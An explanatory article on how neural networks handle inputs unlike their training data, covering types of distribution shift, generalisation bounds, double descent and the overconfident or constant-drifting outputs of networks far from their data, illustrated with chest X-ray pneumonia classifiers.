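# How neural networks respond to inputs unlike their training data, and how far to trust the answers

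## Training pairs, new inputs and the kinds of difference between them

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers using a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. For a chest X-ray, the input is the brightness of every pixel, and the output can be a single number between 0 and 1, read as the probability that the image shows pneumonia. The network computes the output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear step (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). A procedure called training sets the weights from examples.

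Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its correct output y, called the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 such pairs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient network in Indiana. Each input is a frontal chest X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The label records whether the written radiology report pointed to pneumonia, and does the same for eight other findings.

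A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is, given the label. Zech and colleagues used a standard one, cross-entropy. If the network outputs p and the patient has pneumonia, the loss is −log p; if not, it is −log(1 − p). For a patient with pneumonia, an output of 0.9 therefore costs about 0.1 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training lowers the average of this quantity over all n pairs:

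L(w) = (1/n) × [loss(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f_w is the network with weights w. The training program takes a small batch of pairs, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. Zech and colleagues started with a step size of 0.01, divided it by 10 after any pass through the data that did not improve results on a separate set of tuning images, and stopped after three passes without improvement.

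The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes this average, the empirical risk, from the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population that the pairs came from. Developers minimise the empirical risk because they don't have data for the whole population. The training distribution, P_train(x, y), describes that population as a probability distribution. For a network trained at Mount Sinai, it reflects everything that determined who had an X-ray there between 2009 and 2016, on which machine, and how a report became a label.

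### Old images, new images, new hospitals

Suppose the Mount Sinai network receives an X-ray. If the image was among its training pairs, a correct answer is little evidence that it can read other X-rays, since training moved the weights until the output for that image was close to its label. A lookup table would have done as well. An X-ray of a new patient at Mount Sinai is a better test. The network has never processed it, but it is in-distribution because it comes from the same source as the training pairs. To measure error on such images, Zech and colleagues kept 20 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients out of training. Statisticians can use the result of this held-out test to calculate a bound on the error for further images from the same source. Zech and colleagues split the data by patient rather than by image because the NIH images show only 30,805 people, and a second X-ray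 of someone whose first is in the training set is hardly a new input.

If the network is then used in Indiana, its images come from a different distribution, P_use(x, y), which the held-out test in New York did not sample. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls any difference between the two distributions a distribution shift, and stresses that no model can cope with every possible shift. If the new distribution is nothing like the old one, the training pairs carry no information about it, so a developer has to assume something about what changed and what stayed the same.

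### What can change and what stays the same

Any distribution over pairs splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) describes which images occur and how often. P(y|x) is the probability of each label given image x, which is the input-output rule the network is supposed to approximate. P(y) is the share of patients with each label, and P(x|y) is the distribution of images among patients with a given diagnosis. The common kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

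In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The patients in the Mount Sinai data were 63 years old on average and those in the Indiana data about 50, so the mix of hearts, lungs and ribs in the images differs. If any given image would receive the same label in both places, the rule relating images to labels is unchanged. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this case population shift. They consider a predictor from one hospital equally valid at the other, provided that the training data cover the kinds of image the new hospital produces and the model is flexible enough to fit the rule for all of them. A model that is too simple will have fitted the rule best for the images that were common in training.

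In label shift, the reverse case, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. Pneumonia appears in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, against 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. Suppose the hospitals differed in nothing else, and that a certain kind of image was ten times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of pneumonia given that image would be about 84 per cent at Mount Sinai and about 11 per cent at the NIH. Although the disease looks the same at both hospitals, the probabilities learned at one would therefore be wrong at the other, except for images that leave no doubt about the diagnosis. Someone who knows the pneumonia rate at the new hospital can correct for this by reweighting the training pairs of each label.

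Castro and colleagues argue that the natural choice between these two assumptions depends on how the labels were produced. If a person assigns the label by looking at the image, the image causes the label, and a change of patients does not change P(y|x). If the label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes the image, and a change in how common the disease is produces label shift. Labels taken from radiology reports, as in the pneumonia data, don't fit either case cleanly, because the radiologist may have seen the patient's blood tests before writing the report.

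In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes because the labels have come to mean something else, so the old rule is wrong for at least some inputs. The three X-ray collections show how easily this could happen, because each was labelled differently. The NIH used a program with handwritten language rules to turn reports into labels, Indiana used human curators, and for Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues marked up 405 reports by hand and trained a language model on them to label the rest. A report that says "possible early pneumonia" could well count as positive under one procedure and negative under another. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example, in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone, which is why *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes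 that any remedy has to include a later phase of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

An input belongs to a new class if its correct label is outside Y_train, the set of labels that occur in training. The old rule has no entry for such an input, and a classifier with a fixed list of outputs cannot give the right answer whatever its weights are. The NIH images end in 2015 and the Mount Sinai images in 2016, so neither set contains a case of COVID-19. A network trained on them to choose between "normal" and "viral pneumonia" would have no output for the new disease. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a later classifier that does have one. But for a network that only classifies images as "pneumonia or not", COVID-19 pneumonia is an old label with a new appearance rather than a new class. This is a change in P(x|y), which Castro and colleagues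 call manifestation shift. They think nobody can correct it without strong assumptions about its form.

Whether a class is new thus depends on what the old labels covered, and researchers have got this wrong. RVL-CDIP is a widely used collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories. According to the audit *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), several studies tested classifiers on receipts and business cards as examples of unknown document types, although the training category "budget" already contained receipts and "resume" contained business cards. The collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the later researchers had no way to know this.

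Moving a model to a different hospital rarely involves only one kind of shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* finds all five types listed by Castro and colleagues relevant to a single model, which was developed at Duke University and tested on data from two other sources. The patients' ages differed between the data sets, and so did the share of malignant cases, which was 36 of 78 in the Duke test set, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a commercial data set. One of the five types, acquisition shift, has no exact counterpart among the kinds above. It occurs when a different scanner or protocol changes how the same anatomy turns into pixels.

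### Rare inputs and inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is the region of inputs that it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give the standard definition, in which a point x belongs to the support if every open region around x, however small, has positive probability. The definition uses regions because any exact grid of pixel values has practically no chance of turning up twice. The support limits the coverage of any collection of pairs, because *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) describes it as the only region from which labels can ever come, however long the sampling goes on.

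The NIH chest X-rays, for example, were all frontal views, so a lateral view, taken from the side, lies outside the support of that training data. Another million images from the same process would not include one. The other two hospitals' data also contained lateral views, which Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to filter out. The filter classified 187 of 190 Mount Sinai test images correctly, so a few lateral views may have remained in the Mount Sinai data. If so, they are only rare there, and more data would include more of them.

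The textbook correction for covariate shift works only if the inputs seen in use also have some probability of appearing in training. It multiplies the loss on each training pair by P_use(x)/P_train(x). If lateral views made up one in a thousand training images and one in ten images in use, each lateral pair would count a hundred times, and the estimate would depend heavily on a few pairs. If lateral views have probability zero in training, the ratio is infinite and there are no lateral pairs to weight. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) bases a learning guarantee on a related ratio, an event's probability in training divided by its probability in use, taking the lowest value among events that are reasonably common in use. The guarantee holds if that value is above zero, but according to the paper it may be exactly zero in most of the cases that people care about.

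The categories of shift become less clear for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. Suppose a network is trained on photographs of animals and tested on cartoons. *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies this as covariate shift, because the pictures have changed but a cat is still a cat. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) treats it as a case in which the target function itself has changed. Chen and Xia's analysis suggests why the two can disagree without either being mistaken. A distribution determines P(y|x) only where it assigns probability. Elsewhere it is consistent with any value, so the training distribution can't determine whether the rule changed. A radiologist can still tell which lateral views show pneumonia, but that knowledge comes from the radiologist, not the training distribution. Two networks could agree on every image the NIH source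 can produce, and so have the same average loss, yet give opposite answers on every lateral view.

Chen and Xia address this by matching images from the old source with nearby images from the new one, instead of comparing labels at the same point. They choose the matching to keep the total distance small, with a penalty term that makes it unique, and then average the difference in labels across the matched images. This average is defined whether or not the supports overlap, but it measures something slightly different from a same-point comparison, since part of the difference in labels may come from the distance between the matched images.

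### Sources and single inputs

Strictly, "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes a source of data rather than a single input. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that flag unfamiliar inputs, defines one distribution as OOD with respect to another, the reference. A frontal X-ray of a healthy 50-year-old in Indiana could just as well have come from the NIH, even though the two hospitals are different sources. When two sources can produce some of the same images (their supports overlap), no rule can sort images by origin without error, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes.

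*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) defines the term for single inputs in the strictest way, counting an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support. This works for the lateral X-ray, but Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, explain why it is awkward in general. Natural images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel grids, and a little noise is enough to push an image off it. An X-ray with a trace of extra grain, which no doctor would notice, could therefore count as OOD. Using a threshold on probability density instead also causes problems, because density can be high in places that samples almost never reach. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all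 heads, but the chance of seeing it is practically zero. Henning and colleagues add that criteria that allow for this effect apply to sets of inputs, not single inputs.

The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve OOD for new classes, while others include changes of style or setting. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) warn that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress on only one kind. It makes sense to read "an OOD image" as shorthand for an image from a source other than the training distribution. A claim about such images is only as clear as its description of the two sources and how they differ.

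The Indiana hospital that installs the New York network will get a number for every image it feeds in, including lateral views and COVID-19 cases. What does the network compute for such images, and how often is it right? How can the radiologist tell whether to rely on the number? If the hospital retrains the network with its own labelled X-rays, which answers change, and for which patients?

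## Why networks that fit their training data also predict similar new data

The error that a held-out test measures can differ from the true error, meaning the share of wrong answers over the whole source, because the test pairs are only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how large the difference is likely to be. In the basic form that *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives, for n independent measurements between 0 and 1 and any margin ε,

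P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here each measurement is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) uses the same inequality solved for the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true error. For 10,000 pairs and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69, and ε = √(3.69/20,000) ≈ 0.014. If a network gets 8 per cent of such a test wrong, its true error is therefore between about 6.6 and 9.4 per cent. With only 100 pairs the margin is ten times as wide, almost 14 percentage points. The formula contains nothing about the network's size or training, so it would work just as well for a lookup table or a doctor.

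It needs three assumptions. The test pairs must come from the source on which the network will be used. They must be independent, so ten X-rays of one patient are weaker evidence than one X-ray from each of ten patients. And the developer must fix the network before looking at its test results. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) points out that the rule for a fixed classifier doesn't automatically cover error measured on the data used to fit that classifier. Choosing between networks by their test scores causes a milder version of the same problem, which also affects language-model benchmarks with reused or leaked test items. If a developer tests 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 pairs and keeps the best, part of its lead is probably luck. Dividing δ by 1,000 widens the margin from 1.4 points to about 2.3, which covers all 1,000 networks at once.

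### Why a good result is surprising

A held-out test can show that a network generalises without explaining why. Classical learning theory tries to explain this by bounding the generalisation gap for every function the network could compute with some setting of its weights. The bound gets weaker as this class of functions gets more flexible. One measure of flexibility, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

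According to the thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a standard bound of this kind is of the order of √(p/n), for p weights and n training pairs. For a network with 1.65 million weights and 50,000 pairs, this is about 5.7, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The traditional advice was to use few weights, penalise large ones, or stop training before the fit became perfect. The thesis notes that deep networks generalise even though deep learning goes against all three pieces of advice.

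Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle much sharper with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with explicit safeguards against overfitting switched off.

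| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and on the test images they did no better than guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks could even fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share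 that were random.

The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 points in one run and 90 in the other, although the network's size, the images and the training procedure are the same in both. Capacity alone therefore can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues argue that two other standard measures can't explain it either. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, so here it is close to its maximum. Uniform stability measures how much the trained network can change when one training pair changes, but it ignores what the labels are.

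Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why training isn't limited to a small, simple part of the functions that a network can represent. If it were, training on random labels would have left a high training error. They also stress that the random-label result doesn't contradict the classical theorems, which give a guarantee if the class of functions is simple and leave open what happens if it isn't.

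The usual safeguards don't explain the result either. The small Inception network reached 85.75 per cent test accuracy without random cropping of the images or a penalty on large weights (weight decay). Adding both raised it to 89.05 per cent, a useful but small gain by comparison.

### The bias towards simple functions

If many settings of the weights fit the training pairs perfectly, the network's answers on new inputs depend on which setting training reaches. Suppose a linear model has two weights and a single training pair, the input (1, 2) with label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (−5, 5) and (1, 2). On the new input (1, 1), these three give 5, 0 and 3. Gradient descent starting from zero moves the weights only along the direction of the training input, so it ends at (1, 2), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. The loss has no term that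 rewards small weights, so the small weights result from the training procedure.

Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for linear models in general, and that such minimum-norm solutions can predict well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such solution had a test error of only 1.2 per cent. A preprocessing step halved that error but raised the solution's norm from about 220 to 390, so a small norm is a poor guide to which model generalises better.

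*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the bias more generally as a soft preference. Its example is a polynomial with many terms, fitted with a penalty on each term that grows with its power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because the higher terms are penalised more and aren't needed. If the data are noise, the fit uses the higher terms and the curve passes through every point. So the same model can memorise noise and still generalise on data with a simple pattern.

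For neural networks, it is less clear where the preference comes from. Many researchers credit the training algorithm. Wilson thinks they overrate its role, and cites experiments in which others drew weights at random until a setting happened to fit, and got networks that could compete with trained ones on new data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, have since proved a theorem that supports this. Suppose that a small network, d layers deep and w units wide, gives nearly correct outputs on the whole support. Draw the weights of a much larger network, D layers deep and W units wide, uniformly at random from all settings within fixed limits that fit the n training pairs. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which its output is off by more than a set tolerance is at most of the order of

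wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and the dimensions of the input and output. The large network has roughly W²D weights. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is about 10 million, while wdWD is only 300,000. The reason is that the large network can contain a copy of the small one. Only the weights that lead into the copy's units have to be close to particular values, and the rest are largely free. The settings that contain such a copy therefore take up far more volume than the settings that fit the training pairs but generalise badly. A weaker version of the theorem allows for some corrupted labels. Nobody could train a large network by drawing weights at random, so the result doesn't describe actual training. It does show that good generalisation need not depend on a clever optimiser, as long as a small network could have done the job.

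### Double descent

The same bias helps explain why making a network larger can reduce its test error even after it fits the training data perfectly. In the classical picture, test error first falls as a model grows, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called double descent, in which test error peaks around the size at which the model can only just fit all the training pairs, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

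In a linear model, the peak occurs where the number of weights is about equal to the number of pairs. Only one solution then fits the data, and fitting every noisy label can require very large weights. With more weights, many solutions fit, so a preference for small norms can affect which one is found. The larger model can still represent every solution the smaller one could, so the smallest norm that fits the data can shrink but not grow. Wilson shows a matching pattern in a deep network, ResNet-18, trained on images in 100 classes. As its layers became wider, the number of directions in which the data determine the weights rose until the network fit the training data perfectly, then fell along with the test loss.

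Whether the curve breaks the classical rule depends on how one measures model size. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention work by Alicia Curth and others in which the curves for several models return to the ordinary U-shape when one counts an effective number of parameters instead of the actual number. That work did not cover deep networks.

### Counting bits instead of weights

A different type of bound measures the complexity of the network that training actually produced. Before seeing the data, assign a share P(h) to every network h that a computer could store, so that the shares add up to at most 1. Then apply the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality to each network, allowing it a failure probability of δ × P(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following therefore holds for all networks at once, including whichever one training selects:

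true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

In words, the true error is at most the training error plus a penalty, which is small if the network was given a large share in advance or there are many training pairs. A natural choice is to give large shares to networks with short descriptions. For a network that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

With 50,000 pairs and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a penalty of about 0.24. Storing 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each would give a penalty of about 19, so the bound is useful only if the network compresses well. The bound also distinguishes the two runs of the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, so its penalty is greater than 1 however well it compresses. True labels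 follow patterns, so a network that reproduces them may have a much shorter description.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from P, the shares assigned in advance. The penalty is smaller if many similar networks fit equally well, because none of them then has to be specified exactly. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used such methods to show, with at least 95 per cent probability, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

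### Is any of this special to neural networks?

Wilson argues that these effects are not unique to neural networks. His polynomial fits noise perfectly and generalises on structured data, and a Gaussian process (a much older statistical method) reproduces the results for partly random labels on CIFAR-10. Manfred Opper and colleagues had described double descent by 1989. The bounds that cover these effects are also decades old, so Wilson thinks understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He considers other features of neural networks more distinctive, such as how they learn from the data which inputs to treat as similar.

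The replies mostly dispute whether the old bounds explain anything, rather than disputing this comparison. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function simple doesn't make it likely to be right. The length of a description depends on the language, and a compression bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the language chosen beforehand. Wilson answers that real-world data and neural networks share a bias towards short descriptions, but the classical theorems on simple classes did not need this assumption about the world.

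*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, for a large family of PAC-Bayes bounds, a good guarantee is possible only if P already gives enough weight to networks with low error. In practice, researchers often use part of the training data to choose P and the rest to calculate the bound. The result is usually close to what they would get by training on the first part and using the rest as an ordinary held-out test.

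Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined the separate terms of the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. Compressing a network makes it less accurate on the training pairs, and this error affected the final bound more than the complexity term did. The complexity term hardly changed as the number of training pairs grew. Zhang and Louis conclude that a bound can be numerically tight without explaining why a network generalises well.

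The bounds are still valid. If a network fits its training pairs and compresses to a small file, its error on new data from the same source is low. There is still no explanation for why training on real data so often produces networks that compress well.

### Grokking and newer theories

In grokking, a network fits its training pairs long before it can predict new ones. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the term in 2022 for small networks trained on algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. Training accuracy reached its maximum early, while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed poor for many more passes through the data and then rose abruptly. One possible explanation is weight decay, which keeps changing the weights after the fit is perfect and slowly favours a general solution with smaller weights over a memorised one. Held-out pairs are needed to detect the change, because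 training accuracy is the same before and after it.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, offer a single explanation for grokking, double descent and the harmless fitting of noise. A training step that changes the output for one image also changes the outputs for others. Litman and Guo track these influences over the whole of training and divide the possible changes to the training outputs into a "signal channel", where training reduced the loss, and a "reservoir", where it did not. They prove that error left in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new inputs. Noise in the signal channel can do harm, but small random batches push it back and forth, so its effect grows much more slowly than that of a pattern shared by many training examples. In this account, grokking occurs when a real pattern moves from the reservoir into the signal channel.

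Earlier theories of this type assumed that the influences between images barely change during training. Litman and Guo drop that assumption. In one experiment, the influences changed by up to 4.8 times their initial size, but changes in training outputs still predicted changes in test outputs with a correlation of 0.991.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the predicted class changes. In a network trained on MNIST, the average distance along one set of directions grew from about 7 after the first pass through the training data to 11.5 after fifty. The growth came in directions to which the network is insensitive, and many test images lie within the enlarged regions. The paper also measures how far one can move from one training image towards another of the same class before the prediction changes. Over the first ten passes,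 the average of this distance rose almost in step with test accuracy. This is limited evidence that the two are linked, since many quantities rise steadily during training.

### What the results cover

Every bound on error described above assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training pairs. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not one that is in dispute in the debate over generalisation. Even for inputs from that source, the bounds apply only to the average error, so a network with a true error of 5 per cent could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5 per cent of the patients.

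The bounds don't limit the error on data from a different source. Suppose a network has an error of 5 per cent at a hospital whose X-rays never have a white pixel in the top left corner, and we add an instruction that reverses its answer when that pixel is white. The training error, the held-out error and the true error at that hospital stay the same, and the compressed file grows by only a few bytes. At a second hospital, where the scanner prints a white mark in that corner, the instruction would turn an error of 5 per cent into 95 per cent. Litman and Guo's result on how test outputs move does apply to the second hospital's images, but it doesn't determine whether the outputs move towards the correct labels. Other bounds allow for a change of source, but each adds an assumption about how the two sources are related.

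## What a network computes outside the range of its data

A network returns an output for any input of the right format, however far it is from the training data. The type of unit in the network largely determines how the output changes far from that data.

Each unit also adds a constant, called a bias term, to its weighted sum. The usual name for a unit that replaces negative sums with zero is rectified linear unit (ReLU). For any given input, every ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the layers only multiply by fixed weights and add fixed constants, and the whole network reduces to one affine function:

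f(x) = Vx + a

If x is a single number, this is a straight line with slope V until a unit switches, where the line bends. If x is an image, the switching points divide the space of images into flat-sided regions, and the network applies a different affine function in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that convolutional layers, skip connections and max pooling all fit this description. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, according to work reviewed in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026). A deep network can therefore follow a complicated curve closely where it has data.

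Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve x² between −3 and 3 with small networks whose output could bend at most twelve times. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The networks used between ten and twelve bends throughout, so the extra data mostly improved the bends' positions. Beyond x = 3 there were no points to cause another bend. If the last straight piece has the same slope as the curve at x = 3, which is 6, the network computes 6x − 9 from there on. This gives 15 instead of 16 at x = 4, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

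Hein and colleagues prove that any straight line outwards from the origin (the input whose numbers are all zero) eventually stays in one region forever. This is because there are finitely many regions, and they are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left.

### How soon the output becomes linear

This argument doesn't limit how far out the last bend can be. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, supply a rate for networks with two layers of weights. For any direction v from the origin and any step h > 0, they prove that

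f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t → ∞

where β_v is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v at a distance t of the order of 1/ε. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that gradient descent trains in infinitely small steps, an idealisation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and found that a straight line fitted their outputs almost perfectly (R² above 0.99) as soon as the inputs left the training range.

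The theorem concerns inputs far from the origin. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) finds that for new inputs very close to the origin, the output can follow a quadratic curve instead.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. Xu and colleagues also prove that, when the correct rule is linear, the network converges to it everywhere, including arbitrarily far away, as the number of training pairs grows. The proof assumes that the support of the training data contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it.

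Ordinary linear regression needs much less variety in its training data, because it has only one slope for each input number. A ReLU network can have different slopes on either side of zero, so if one of the input numbers is always positive in training, the data don't determine the slope for negative values. The networks' errors outside the range were much larger when the training data left out some directions in this way, or when one input number never varied. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations do harm for a similar reason. For example, if the training images show camels only in deserts, they lack some combinations of animal and background.

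Building the non-linear part of a task into the network can extend this success to non-linear rules. For example, an algorithm that finds the shortest route between two towns repeatedly adds road lengths and takes a minimum. If the architecture takes the minimum, the trained part only has to learn the addition. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks with suitable built-in operations predicted well on graphs with new sizes and road lengths.

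Other types of unit produce other continuations. A tanh unit outputs a value between −1 and 1. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that the output of a tanh network of any depth approaches a constant as the input moves further in any direction, so neither tanh nor ReLU networks can continue a wave. Many transformers use the GELU, a smoothed ReLU. A single GELU flattens out on one side, but a trained network usually contains units that flatten out on opposite sides. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x² between −3 and 3, and its output rose in both directions. It gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000.

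### Near-certainty far from the data

A classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two classes, the probability of the leading class depends only on the gap between the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 2 between the two scores gives a probability of 0.88. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every number in the input by 5 also multiplies both scores by 5, so the gap becomes 10 and the probability rises to 0.99995, even though only the scale of the input has changed. Bias terms add a fixed amount to the gap, which matters less as the input gets larger.

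Hein and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the probability of one class approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two classes have exactly the same weights within a region, which is very likely to be true of a trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but the classifier still becomes nearly certain, only further from the origin.

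To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Pixel brightness has a maximum, and most of the scaled images exceeded it, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But when they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, the networks still had more than 95 per cent confidence on at least 98.7 per cent of the images.

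Adding noise images to the training data, and penalising confident answers on them and on the nearby variants that get the most confident answers, reduced the problem. This raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 but left the factor for CIFAR-100 at 9.9. The theorem still holds for networks trained this way, because they still consist of affine pieces. It doesn't hold for radial basis function networks, in which each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training points, so all the classes become about equally probable far from the data.

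### Drifting towards a constant answer

The same networks were less confident on ordinary photographs of things they had not been trained to classify. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95 per cent on its own test images, 80 per cent on house numbers and 74 per cent on classrooms. The last two averages are still too high, since none of the network's ten classes is correct for a house number or a classroom.

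Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a broader pattern of this kind. As images or texts became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards one constant answer, whatever the input. The constant was close to the best answer for someone who has to predict without looking at the input, which they define as

the constant c that minimises (1/n) × [loss(c, y₁) + … + loss(c, yₙ)]

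The constant c is the share of each label in the training data for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, and the average label for a network trained with squared error. The experiments covered eight data sets, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. To measure how unfamiliar a new data set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily this classifier told them apart, the closer the original network's outputs were to c.

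Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's intermediate numbers, called features. Each layer's weights amplify features in some directions much more than in others. The features of training images lie mostly in the strongly amplified directions, more so than the features of unfamiliar images. The signal from an unfamiliar image therefore shrinks from layer to layer, and the bias terms, which don't depend on the image, make up a growing part of the output. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the bias terms, the output was close to the constant. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a compatible result for a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. Training separated these five classes into distinct clusters but left the digits 5 to 9 mixed together.

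For a network trained on the Mount Sinai X-rays, the constant would be about 0.34, the share of those images with pneumonia. If the network reverted to it completely on lateral views, it would give every patient that same number. In Indiana, where about one image in a hundred shows pneumonia, this would be a large overestimate, and a radiologist could easily mistake it for a cautious reading of the image. Rocha and colleagues consider a plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than an absurdly large number, because it attracts less suspicion.

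A developer can choose a loss for which the best constant output is a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for naming the correct class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to decline. This network declined more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier, whose training labels didn't include declining, kept choosing a class.

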